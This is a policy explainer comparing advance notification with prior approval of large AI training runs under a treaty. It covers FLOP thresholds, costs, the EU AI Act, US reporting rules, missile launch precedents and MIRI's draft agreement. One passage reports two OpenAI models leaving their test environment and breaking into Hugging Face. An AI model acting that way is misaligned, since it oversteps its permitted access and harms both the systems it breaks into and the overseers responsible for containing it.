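# Advance notification versus prior approval of large AI training runs under an international treaty

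## Training runs, thresholds and the range of possible rules

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run sets or changes those numbers, and the biggest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Some researchers and campaign groups want an international treaty to limit such runs because they fear that one could produce a system that helps people build weapons or that nobody can control. Such a treaty must specify what a developer has to do before starting a large run. Under advance notification, the developer announces the run and may go ahead without waiting for an answer, while prior approval requires the developer to wait for permission from an international body.

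States that join the treaty are its parties, and the agency or council they set up to run it is the treaty body. The developer designs the training run and will own the model. The operator runs the data center where the training takes place, and is often a different company. A filing is the set of documents sent to the treaty body, either as a notice or as an application. The duty to file begins at a threshold, which is a run size measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). These are single steps of arithmetic, and a modern chip performs hundreds of trillions of them every second.

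### One run under two rules

A hypothetical developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would take about 29 days. It settles the plan on 1 March and wants to start on 29 March. That gap is realistic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, estimates that developers typically fix the allocation of chips three to four weeks before training begins, though the estimate is based on limited public information.

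Under advance notification, the developer files on 1 March. Officials at the treaty body read the notice, may ask questions, and arrange to monitor the data center. Training begins on 29 March whether or not they have finished, and the developer has its model on 27 April. Suppose the officials discover on 10 April, twelve days into the run, that the developer's security plan is far too weak. To halt training, they need the power to issue a stop order, an instruction to pause or end a run already under way. Even then, the developer holds a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model from which the run can resume, with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training already completed.

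With prior approval, the developer submits the same documents on 1 March as an application. If review takes sixty days (an assumption; a treaty could set ten or two hundred), the treaty body answers on 30 April. It finds the weak security plan before there is a model to steal, and can refuse the run or require a better plan. If it approves the run, the model is ready on 29 May, a month later than under advance notification. To keep its original start date, the developer would have had to apply in late January, about a month before it had settled its plans.

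Officials get the same facts on the same day under prior approval and advance notification. If they are slow to respond, the developer has to wait under prior approval but can start the run under advance notification, which leaves the treaty body without control over it.

### How long a run takes and what it costs

Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, usually by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers then fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Every stage changes the model's parameters, so each is a training run in the sense used here. The later stages are growing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of the computation for its R1 model after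 pre-training.

The length of a run follows from its size and from the hardware:

duration = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the maximum number of operations one chip can perform per second, about 990 trillion FLOP (990 TFLOP/s) for an H100. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the chips reach in practice, which is below 100 percent because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in roughly 250,000 seconds, or three days.

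| Run size (FLOP) | H100 chips | Duration | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 16 | 18 days | 7,000 | $21,000 |
| 10^24 | 10,000 | 3 days | 700,000 | $2.1 million |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 29 days | 7 million | $21 million |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 29 days | 70 million | $207 million |
| 10^27 | 100,000 | 292 days | 700 million | $2.1 billion |

The costs use the market price for 28 November, $2.95 per chip-hour, reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At those prices, the 10^26 run would cost between $192 million and $248 million. Prices also change over time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour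 in October 2025. Large developers often own their chips and many use newer ones, so the last column is a benchmark, not a record of what any developer paid. It also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

The formula also matters for enforcement, because a developer can reach the same total with fewer chips by running them for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that has drafted an agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development, gives an example in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Sixteen H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That figure assumes full utilisation, and at 40 percent the run would take five years. A small hidden cluster is therefore impractical for a run of that size but adequate for one of 10^22 FLOP. A treaty with a lower threshold depends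 more on finding small clusters, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of sixteen chips.

### Why treaty drafts act before training

A government could leave training alone and regulate only the release of models, as it does with many products. MIRI objects that nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and that a sufficiently dangerous one may by then be impossible to contain. The physicist Anthony Aguirre writes in *How to not build AGI* (2025) that a developer that has spent a fortune on a system will be under great pressure to use it, and that others will be tempted to leak or steal it. Theft and internal use can both happen before release, when a release rule does not yet apply.

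Tests of finished models are also not dependable enough for a release rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes evaluation as an immature science in which rewording a prompt can change the results considerably. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

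However, a regulator that acts early has less information. Erben and colleagues warn that what a developer can report before training may be of limited use for assessing risk, since there is no model to assess. They recommend a short early notice to the regulator, a fuller submission once training ends and another when the model is final. An official who must decide before the run can judge its size, the hardware, the security arrangements and the developer's plans. That is enough to refuse a run that is too big or badly guarded, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting that a particular model will be dangerous. This limitation matters more for prior approval, where the early filing has to support a decision, than for advance notification, where it only has to alert the regulator.

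### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Since no one can measure danger before training, drafters measure computation, or "compute". Erben and colleagues give four reasons for this choice. First, compute roughly tracks capability. In data on 231 language models, those trained with more compute predicted text with less error. Second, developers can estimate compute before training. Third, outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, can check it without seeing the model's inner design. Fourth, compute tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small organisations. Other measures are harder to apply. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers have found no standard way to measure the quality of training data and that model architecture is hard to quantify. The campaign group PauseAI, which would include expected capabilities in its threshold, admits that these are hard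 to predict.

Aguirre observes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Either proxy can fail. A model trained on better data with better methods can outperform one that used more compute. The compute needed for a given capability also falls by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that MIRI cites but considers too low. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today will take about 10^25 in two years. Models below a fixed threshold will therefore become more capable over time, which is why most drafts provide for regular revision.

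Thresholds can also be revised upward. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would overload the officials who assess them. They wanted to single out the ten or twenty most advanced models. A treaty meant to keep every model below a fixed level of capability would have to lower its threshold instead.

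A treaty needs a rule for counting training compute as well as a numerical threshold, or developers will split and rearrange their work to stay under the threshold. Developers often "distil" a large model, using its outputs to train a smaller one. Suppose the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one 10^24. In the *Appendixes* to Aguirre's essay, the small model's training compute includes that of the large model, so the total is slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. A rule that counted only the final run would give 10^24, about a hundred times less. Frequent updates also make counting difficult, since a developer that retrains its model every few weeks has no obvious single run to file.

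In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, the thresholds proposed for an international agreement range from 10^21 FLOP, about $2,000 of chip time at current prices, to 10^25, about $21 million. Most are lower than the thresholds in national measures. The choice between notification and prior approval depends partly on where the threshold is set. Requiring prior approval at 10^25 FLOP would affect a limited number of wealthy companies, while at 10^21 university groups would have to apply to an international agency for permission to run ordinary experiments. The review fairly describes compute as an "initial filter", since a threshold can select the runs that deserve attention, but something else has to determine which of them should go ahead.

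### From no duty to prohibition

Advance notification and prior approval are two points on a longer scale of possible rules. At the bottom, a developer has no duty before training. Registration puts the run on an official list, possibly after it has started. Advance notification requires the developer to tell the treaty body before the run starts. A treaty can add a fixed waiting period between filing and start, and the run proceeds unless the treaty body objects in that time. Prior approval reverses that default, so the run cannot start until the treaty body approves it. At the top is prohibition, under which the run cannot go ahead unless the parties change the treaty.

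Aguirre's essay, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in 2025, puts several of these rules on one scale. Its *Appendixes* sort AI systems by autonomy (the ability to carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight), generality (breadth of use) and intelligence (matching human experts at the tasks the system does best).

| Tier | Which systems | Duty before training |
|---|---|---|
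| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan |
| RT-4 | Any model above 10^27 FLOP of training, or above 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

A treaty that followed this pattern could apply different rules to different runs. However, compute decides only the top tier. For the other tiers, the developer must know before training how capable the model will be, while the case for compute thresholds rests on the premise that nobody knows this. The imagined run of 10^26 FLOP could fall in RT-2 or RT-3 depending on the developer's forecast, and the developer would gain from predicting modest capabilities. The approving authority in RT-3 is also national. Aguirre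 hopes such measures will reach the international level, possibly with international agencies reviewing the safety evidence, but the tiers themselves give a treaty body no applications to decide.

Other proposals add a category between approval and prohibition by reserving the largest runs for a joint international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft, included in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, reserves runs above 10^23 FLOP for such a laboratory and bans all runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Approval can also be given in stages during a run. Aguirre describes chips that perform a licensed amount of training and then stop until they receive new permission.

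### The position in late 2026

Treaties limiting training runs have been drafted, but none is in force. The EU and some national governments have their own notification rules, but no international body receives filings. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The summit that produced it ended without a binding agreement on AI, and Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the two sides went no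 further than agreeing to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents. Such notices would cover things that have already gone wrong, which is a much smaller commitment than announcing a training run in advance.

Advocates have meanwhile turned to measures that could start sooner. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift computing power away from making models more capable and disclose how they use their chips, with an independent auditor checking the disclosures. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year, and they would use that year to set up a more durable regime, such as MIRI's.

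## How an advance notification rule works

An advance notification rule must specify which planned runs developers have to report, how early they must file, what the notice contains, who receives it and what the recipient may do next. The EU's 2024 AI Act is a useful example because it specifies these things for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. However, it regulates products on the European market, so a treaty would have to differ from it in several places.

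### What triggers the duty

Counting the FLOP behind a finished model is easier than deciding when a plan is firm enough to report. The current text of Article 52 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires a company to notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition covers runs that have not begun.

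The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company "knows" that a model will cross the notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers allocate their chips before the main pre-training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before that run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission. If it is lower, they should track their compute use and notify the Commission once the total looks likely to exceed the threshold.

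The estimate is cumulative because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model from the start of the main pre-training run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as part of the same model. A developer that plans 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning therefore has to notify, even though neither stage crosses the threshold alone.

The EU's notification duty applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A training run can fall outside the duty if its model never reaches that market. To catch dangerous models before anyone uses or steals them, a treaty would have to apply the duty to the training run itself.

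### How early the notice arrives

A developer's plans become firmer as the run approaches. Erben and colleagues set out what it is likely to know at each stage:

| Stage | Time before training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months | Design concepts, approximate model size, the most compute it could use |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months | Rough number of parameters, amount of data, a preliminary plan |
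| Scaling experiments (small trial runs) | 2 to 6 weeks | Compute estimates backed by test results |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks | The final configuration and a high-confidence estimate |

They recommend notification at the last of these stages. Their timing is uncertain because it conflicts with their other estimate of three to four weeks. The difference matters because the EU's two weeks are counted forward from the moment of knowledge, not back from the start of the training run.

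The imagined developer that settled its plan on 1 March would have to file by 15 March, two weeks before training. If it instead commits its chips on 19 March, ten days before the start, the deadline falls on 2 April, four days into the run. By then the model has already received about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which is more than the threshold. The Act also requires companies to file "without delay", which should bring most notices in sooner but does not guarantee the Commission any warning.

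A treaty could guarantee warning by requiring notice a set number of days before a training run starts, such as thirty. Many developers would still be running scaling experiments then, so they would have to file an estimate and correct it later. The right number of days also depends on what officials intend to do. Erben and colleagues point out that if preparing to test a model takes four weeks, the notice must arrive at least four weeks before the model is complete. A notice on the first day of a 29-day run would barely meet that need, and it would come too late for officials or anyone else to inspect the data center before training starts.

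For developers that retrain their models continuously, Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should begin when the developer commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

### What the notice contains

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before and during training, and to share details with governments where publication would be unwise. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, lists eight kinds of information that companies could share and weighs the use of each against the risks of publishing it.

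| Information | What a recipient can do with it | Concern about publication |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Schedule testers and security support | Competitors can infer release dates |
| Expected compute in FLOP | See whether the run crosses a threshold | It hints at costs and performance |
| Training data, such as whether they include biological sequences | Judge whether the model may have dangerous biological skills | Good data are a competitive asset, and disclosure may invite copyright suits |
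| Expected capabilities and risk level | Prepare for new risks | It hints at performance |
| Plans to monitor the model during training | Check that the developer would notice surprises | It could expose weaknesses to hackers |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Identify who is responsible and look for undeclared runs | It may help attackers choose a target |
| Physical, personnel and computer security | Spot weak protection and offer help | It could guide an attacker |
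| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Judge whether the testing is serious | Slight, since companies usually publish this afterwards |

The EU asks for far less at this stage. The notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it. This is enough to establish that the threshold applies, but it does not cover security or data. Erben and colleagues would add the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the assumptions behind the estimate, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timetable.

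Those additions would let an official calculate the compute in two ways. One works from the hardware, with the same formula that gives the length of a run. The other uses the design of the model. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word in the training data. A model with 830 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 FLOP, which matches what the imagined developer's 100,000 chips deliver in 29 days. If the developer declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under the EU threshold but listed the same chips and dates, the declared figure would be too low by a factor of eleven.

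Belfield proposes comparing a training run's compute, duration, dataset size and expected capability. A mismatch would give officials a reason to ask questions, but the comparison would not expose a developer that falsified all the figures consistently. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the EU, US and UK have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies' billing records offer a partial check, because they already show which chips a customer used and for how long. They do not cover developers that own their data centers, and no single provider's records reveal a run split among several providers.

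### Who receives it and what they may do

Belfield divides the information between the public and "trusted actors" such as a company's home government. For example, a company might announce that its security meets its commitments, but tell only the government which defences it has installed. A treaty adds a recipient that he does not consider in that paper, an international body whose members include rival states. An American company willing to describe its defences to Washington may well refuse to tell a body that includes China. To address this, the treaty body could receive the dates, compute and location while the security details stay with the national government, but the body would then have to trust that government's judgement of those details.

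In the EU, developers file notices with the European Commission's AI Office through a secure system called EU SEND, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Filing a notice does not start an approval process. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, and its developer must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A developer may argue in its notice that its model is an exception, and the Commission must accept or reject the argument and give reasons. The duties apply in the meantime, and the Commission's decision does not determine whether training may continue. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the developer.

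These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. As it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market. It prefers to begin with technical discussions. None of these powers allows it to stop a training run, and the strongest take effect only when a company offers the model to customers.

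The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has few people to read the replies. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, whereas Erben and colleagues cited aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP by 2026. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The 10^25 FLOP threshold is also under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, and raising it would reduce the number of notices.

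A notice before training also reveals little about what happens later. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. A treaty body that received only the opening notice would be in the same position, so it would also need reports during and after the run.

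### The American reporting duty and its end

The United States had a reporting duty before the EU's took effect. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the largest models or owning very large computing clusters. The order set the general threshold for models at 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies would have reported on their development work, their cybersecurity and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, according to *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

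Under the proposed US rule, companies would have reported to the Commerce Department every quarter and answered its follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Each report would have covered runs planned for the next six months, so officials could have had much more warning than the EU provides. However, a run planned and started between two reports would have appeared only in the second. The rule drew its authority partly from a law on US industrial capacity for defence, and it would have given officials information but no power to delay a run.

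The department had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the episode as proof that governments can administer compute-based reporting, but that is a generous reading, because the order lasted less than fifteen months and the permanent system never began. The episode is better evidence of how easily one government can abandon such a duty when no other state is entitled to the reports, as other states would be under a treaty.

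The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a newer bill drafted in July, would register companies. A large developer could not develop a model above 10^26 FLOP without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement, which the company would renew every year, would identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people. Officials would learn from the statement who can carry out large runs, but not when the next one begins.

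### Missile launch notices

Nuclear powers have exchanged advance notices for decades without giving one another a veto. In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead. They send each notice, which gives the planned date, launch area and area of impact, between permanently staffed centers in the two capitals. A notice remains valid for four days from the planned date, so a short delay does not require a new one. The receiving side cannot object to the launch, but it learns in advance that the missile about to appear on its radar is a test.

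The agreement has held up well. Russia took over the Soviet obligations. In 2023, when it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, it said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024, it gave Washington about half an hour's warning before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the agreement does not cover missiles of that range. The warning reduced the danger that the United States would misread the launch, but it did not protect the city.

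The Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment of 2002 that is not legally binding, extends the practice to more than 140 states. They agree to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and to make yearly declarations about their programmes. The code sets no minimum notice period. Its record is more uneven. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined. Russia suspended its notices in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States did not promise to start until 2010.

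A notice is also useless if it does not reach the right people. Norway gave notice before launching a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible attack. Their warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. An AI treaty body with a few dozen staff and hundreds of filings would also struggle to get notices to the right people, though the problem would unfold more slowly.

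Missile launch notification is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. A state testing a missile benefits from giving notice because it wants its rival to know that the launch is harmless, but a developer gains much less from announcing a training run. Satellites also detect missile launches within minutes, exposing any that were not announced, while a training run in an ordinary data center can remain hidden. Most importantly, a launch notice removes the main danger it addresses, a mistaken response by the rival, but announcing a training run does not reduce the danger from the model.

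### The case for notification

The best argument for notification is that states might accept it. Under prior approval, a government could vote against a run by a rival's company, or stall it with questions, and present this as caution. States that expected such treatment would stay out of the treaty or demand a veto over refusals, which could leave the treaty body unable to refuse any important run. A rival cannot block a run that requires only notification. The missile agreements suggest that even hostile states can keep exchanging notices, and in their September talks the United States and China were prepared to go no further than notices of incidents.

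Notification is also cheap. Belfield argues that companies already hold all the information on his list, because nobody begins a frontier training run without planning its dates, hardware and security. If a notice cost $1 million to prepare, a deliberately high guess, it would add about half a percent to the $207 million cost of chip time in the imagined run. The notice would not delay the run. The fear that competitors will learn too much is a more serious drawback, and it depends on how well the treaty body keeps secrets.

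Each notice would contain a forecast of the model's capabilities and a description of the planned tests, and officials could later compare both with what happened. After several dozen runs, they would know which developers forecast well, how often training produces surprises and whether companies carry out the tests they announce. A body that had to approve runs from its first day would make its first decisions without this experience.

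One objection is that notification only provides information, so a developer with dangerous plans can describe them accurately, file on time and go ahead. The notice might also speed up a race. Belfield reports that companies may fear competitors will change their plans to beat an announced date, and governments could react to each other's runs in the same way.

Defenders can reply that states can act on what they learn. A home government can use its own laws to stop or change the run, or have its security services help protect the model. Testing bodies can reserve staff, and cybersecurity agencies can prepare for the release. Other governments can protest, ask for an inspection or restrict chip supplies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let only developers that submit to oversight accumulate the chips a frontier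 run requires, which would give a company a strong reason to file.

This reply is convincing when the home government shares the concern. In the imagined run, a government that received the notice on 1 March would have four weeks to insist on better security before training began. The reply is much weaker when the government wants the run to go ahead, perhaps because it believes it is in a race. Other states could then apply only diplomatic and economic pressure, and would have less than a month to do so. A waiting period would give them longer, but would lose some of the simplicity that makes notification attractive.

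### Notification as a first step

Belfield's 2024 paper presents notification as the first of several steps. Companies would start by telling their government about planned frontier runs. As models became more capable, regulators would also require a risk assessment before each run. This could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear power plant operators must submit. It would probably include evidence about expected capabilities, security details and testing plans, and independent assessors could review it. In time, particular runs might need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do. If regulators were not satisfied that the risks were low enough, the run should not go ahead.

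Belfield describes this sequence for national regulators. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor the national systems, and states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. He would also have regulators halt unannounced runs, so even his first stage includes some power to stop training.

The sequence is attractive because each stage prepares officials and developers for the next. Officials learn what developers plan by reading notices, and learn to judge those plans by reviewing risk assessments, before they have to make binding decisions. Developers would already be producing most of the documents that an application requires.

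However, nothing guarantees that the later stages will follow. The United States and Russia have exchanged launch notices for 38 years without moving towards approval of each other's launches, and the American reporting duty for AI ended before it could become stricter. A government that accepted notification because it rules out a veto has little reason to accept a veto later. Belfield expects that building these institutions may take years or decades, and a dangerous model could arrive sooner. Negotiators who want notification to lead to approval could write the later stages into the original treaty, with a date or a compute level at which each takes effect. They would then have to secure agreement on approval before the first notice was filed, which gives up part of the advantage of starting with notification.

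## How a prior approval rule works

Article IV of the MIRI draft agreement sets out a procedure for approving individual training runs, the last stage in Belfield's sequence. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

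### The procedure in MIRI's draft

Article IV of the draft lets developers train without telling anyone below 10^22 FLOP, requires approval between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. The prohibition starts at 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Anyone can already download many of those models, so states cannot stop people from using them, but they can stop large modifications.

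At the rental prices used earlier, runs that need approval would cost between $21,000 and $2.1 million in chip time. The imagined run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times over the limit, so no inspector could approve it. Even models that were somewhat behind the frontier in 2025 exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI would therefore prohibit the most powerful models and require approval for medium-sized ones. Reviewing medium-sized runs helps the treaty body detect banned research into better training methods and track how capable such models are becoming, so that it can lower the thresholds if necessary.

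Suppose a developer wants to train a translation model with 10^23 FLOP. On 1,000 H100 chips, this would take about three days and cost about $207,000. The developer's government must report the run to the treaty body before training starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP, which is much more than an EU notice requires.

Officials then examine the code and data, either at the data center or through a secure connection. The developer's side supervises their access and logs what they open. The officials can ask for more documents and can refuse the run if they are not shown enough. They also agree in advance on which small changes the developer may make during training. Otherwise, a developer that adjusted its settings to fix a fault might need a new approval halfway through a three-day run.

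Next, one American and one Chinese inspector, both present at the data center, must approve the run in writing. Either can withhold approval or require changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on a permitted list, and they may not remove data or storage devices. Article IV sets no deadline for them, although an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 30-day clause.

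Once training begins, the treaty body can monitor it and request checkpoints, including the finished model. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause in that run or in a whole class of runs. A party that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it.

The head of the treaty body can exempt activities that seem safe, such as safety evaluations and work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology. An exemption can create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, or allow larger runs under supervision.

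An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, oversees the treaty body, and each member can veto the body's decisions. The text makes no exception for pause orders. Either country can therefore block a run before it starts, but once training is under way, the United States could also veto a pause to an American run, even if the run alarmed everyone else. Negotiators who wanted caution both before and during training would have to exempt pause orders from the veto.

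MIRI has not changed the basic procedure since November 2025. Its May 2026 *Summary* still requires approval from both inspectors, and the version Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the same thresholds. The *Summary* also describes a gradual route to the agreement, in which the United States and China would notify each other of major runs before negotiating any limits. MIRI therefore agrees with Belfield that notification could come first, but regards it as preparation for a halt.

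### How many people must agree

A 2023 proposal uses a different decision rule, which requires inspectors to oversee runs above a lower threshold and forbids runs above an upper one by default. A developer can get an exception to the upper limit only if a supermajority of an expert board finds its safety measures convincing and the representatives of all the parties agree. The proposal also reserves a fixed share of each supervised run's compute for testing. Unlike Article IV of MIRI's draft, it lets developers appeal if inspectors pause a run.

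Each added veto lowers the chance of approval. If *n* examiners each approve a run with probability *p*, and decide independently, the chance that all of them approve is:

P = p^n

Suppose each examiner approves 90 percent of safe runs and 30 percent of dangerous ones. These figures are invented to show how the rules compare. The expert board in the table has nine members and needs six votes to approve a run.

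| Decision rule | Chance of approving a safe run | Chance of approving a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 90% | 30% |
| Two examiners, each with a veto | 81% | 9% |
| Ten examiners, each with a veto | 35% | Less than 0.001% |
| Six votes on a board of nine | 99% | 2.5% |
| The board, plus two parties with vetoes | 80% | 0.2% |
| The board, plus ten parties with vetoes | 35% | Less than 0.001% |

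The board alone does better than two veto-holders in both columns, because a few mistaken members cannot decide the outcome. This result depends on the examiners making independent mistakes. Experts who read the same filing and trust the same immature tests would often miss the same danger, so a real board would approve more dangerous runs than the table shows. Each added veto would also block fewer additional runs, since the examiners would tend to refuse the same ones.

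Rivalry makes vetoes more likely to block safe runs. If the American inspector approves 90 percent of safe American runs but the Chinese inspector approves only half of them, the chance of approval falls to 45 percent. Governments still want vetoes because they do not trust a board they cannot control to decide on a rival's AI. The 2023 proposal is meant to combine expert judgement with political consent, but with ten parties the vetoes remove almost all of the board's advantage for safe runs. MIRI reduces this problem by giving only two states a veto at the start.

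### Which proposals include approval

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing an international AI agreement in *How to Catch a GPU* and find that four include approval before training. Half of the eight set limits on training: MIRI's draft, Aguirre's essay, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The other four, which concentrate on verifying compliance, are by Akash Wasil and colleagues, Ben Harack and colleagues, Mauricio Baker and colleagues, and Aaron Scher with Lisa Thiergart.

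| Proposal | Approval before training | Inspectors on site | Runs needing a licence or monitoring (FLOP) | Prohibition above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Yes | Yes | 10^22 to 10^24 | 10^24 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes | Yes | 10^25 to 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | Yes | No | 10^25 to 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Harack and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No | Yes | None | 10^25 |
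| Wasil and colleagues | No | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Baker and colleagues | No | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scher and Thiergart | No | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |

Three of the four proposals with training limits include prior approval. The fourth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, bans all runs above 10^25 FLOP and has no middle range in which officials must judge each case. The hypothetical run of 10^26 FLOP would be illegal under that proposal and under MIRI's, but under *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay, its developer could seek permission from a national regulator. States would have to concede much more under MIRI's draft, because an inspector from a rival state must sign the approval.

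### Making a refusal effective

A refusal achieves little if the developer can switch on its chips anyway. MIRI's draft would therefore move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, and initially give inspectors continuous physical access. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras to watch the chips, and sensors to measure their power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared computation to check that the developer did what it reported. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would turn the chips off and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. As a last resort, the operator could cut power to the whole facility from a single point. This is reliable but expensive, because it also stops the facility from running existing models for customers.

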